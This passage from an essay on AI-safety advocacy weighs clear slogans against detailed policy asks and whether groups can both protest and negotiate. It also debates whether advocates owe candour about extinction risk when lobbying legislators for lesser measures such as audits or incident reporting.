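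### Voters, staff and who does the talking

Much of the advice conflicts because it is meant for different audiences. Elmore chose "Pause AI" as a slogan partly because it is hard to misunderstand. "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything, including rules that suit the largest companies. Voters need that clarity, but a legislative aide drafting a clause needs the details that the slogan leaves out. Shlegeris talks to company engineers, who will ask whether the measure works and how much it costs.

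The Humane League both protests and negotiates, which suggests that one group can do both when its demands are specific and it stops protesting once a company agrees. This is harder for a group that wants an AI pause, because a company that agrees to an audit hasn't met its demand, so the group has no reason to stop protesting. Leaving protest and negotiation to separate organisations avoids that problem, but in AI these organisations often draw on the same small circle of people and donors, and opponents can point this out.

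Soares thinks advocates can at least speak about both strong and weaker measures. In a footnote to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he suggests politely telling a senator what one believes, offering to explain why, and then working together "in areas where our interests overlap". For example, an advocate could tell an aide that she would stop the race to superintelligence if she could, and that she has come to discuss a bill on incident reporting. The aide might then suspect that the bill is a first step toward that, but he would probably find out her views anyway.

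### Is candour owed regardless?

The two camps disagree less about candour than they seem to. The advocate who warned against radical proposals in 2024 warmly praised the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and the scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the dangers. Both described a risk without demanding drastic measures, and the advocate objected only to such demands.

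Many organisations are more cautious than that. The head of one small think tank described a joint submission that about ten groups made to an international consultation in 2026. Most of the groups had signed a public call for limits on AI, but their submission named no specific risk, not even hacking, because they wanted officials to keep reading. After two weeks of deliberation, the think tank sent its own version, which named the risks.

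Soares defends candour mostly on the grounds that it works, so evidence could in principle change his mind. Elmore adds that it would feel wrong to her not to warn the public, and Leahy and Gabe call this kind of silence lying. For people who see honesty as a duty, a survey in which extinction scores 14 out of 100 is a reason to explain the risk better rather than talk about something else.

Even a strict duty of candour wouldn't make everyone ask for a pause, because honest people believe different things. One commenter on Soares's essay explained that someone who puts the risk at 25% can see many ways a movement to stop AI might make matters worse. He compared such a movement to the Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's regime without settling what should replace it. Someone with this view can't honestly say "this should stop" without adding how. The duty also doesn't determine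 which bill to support. Someone who wants a pause can honestly lobby for audits if she is open about wanting a pause, just as a campaigner who wants a $20 minimum wage can ask for $15. Her honesty would be harder to defend if she supported Clare's planning system because she expected every company to fail the tests, but told legislators that she only wanted AI to be safe.
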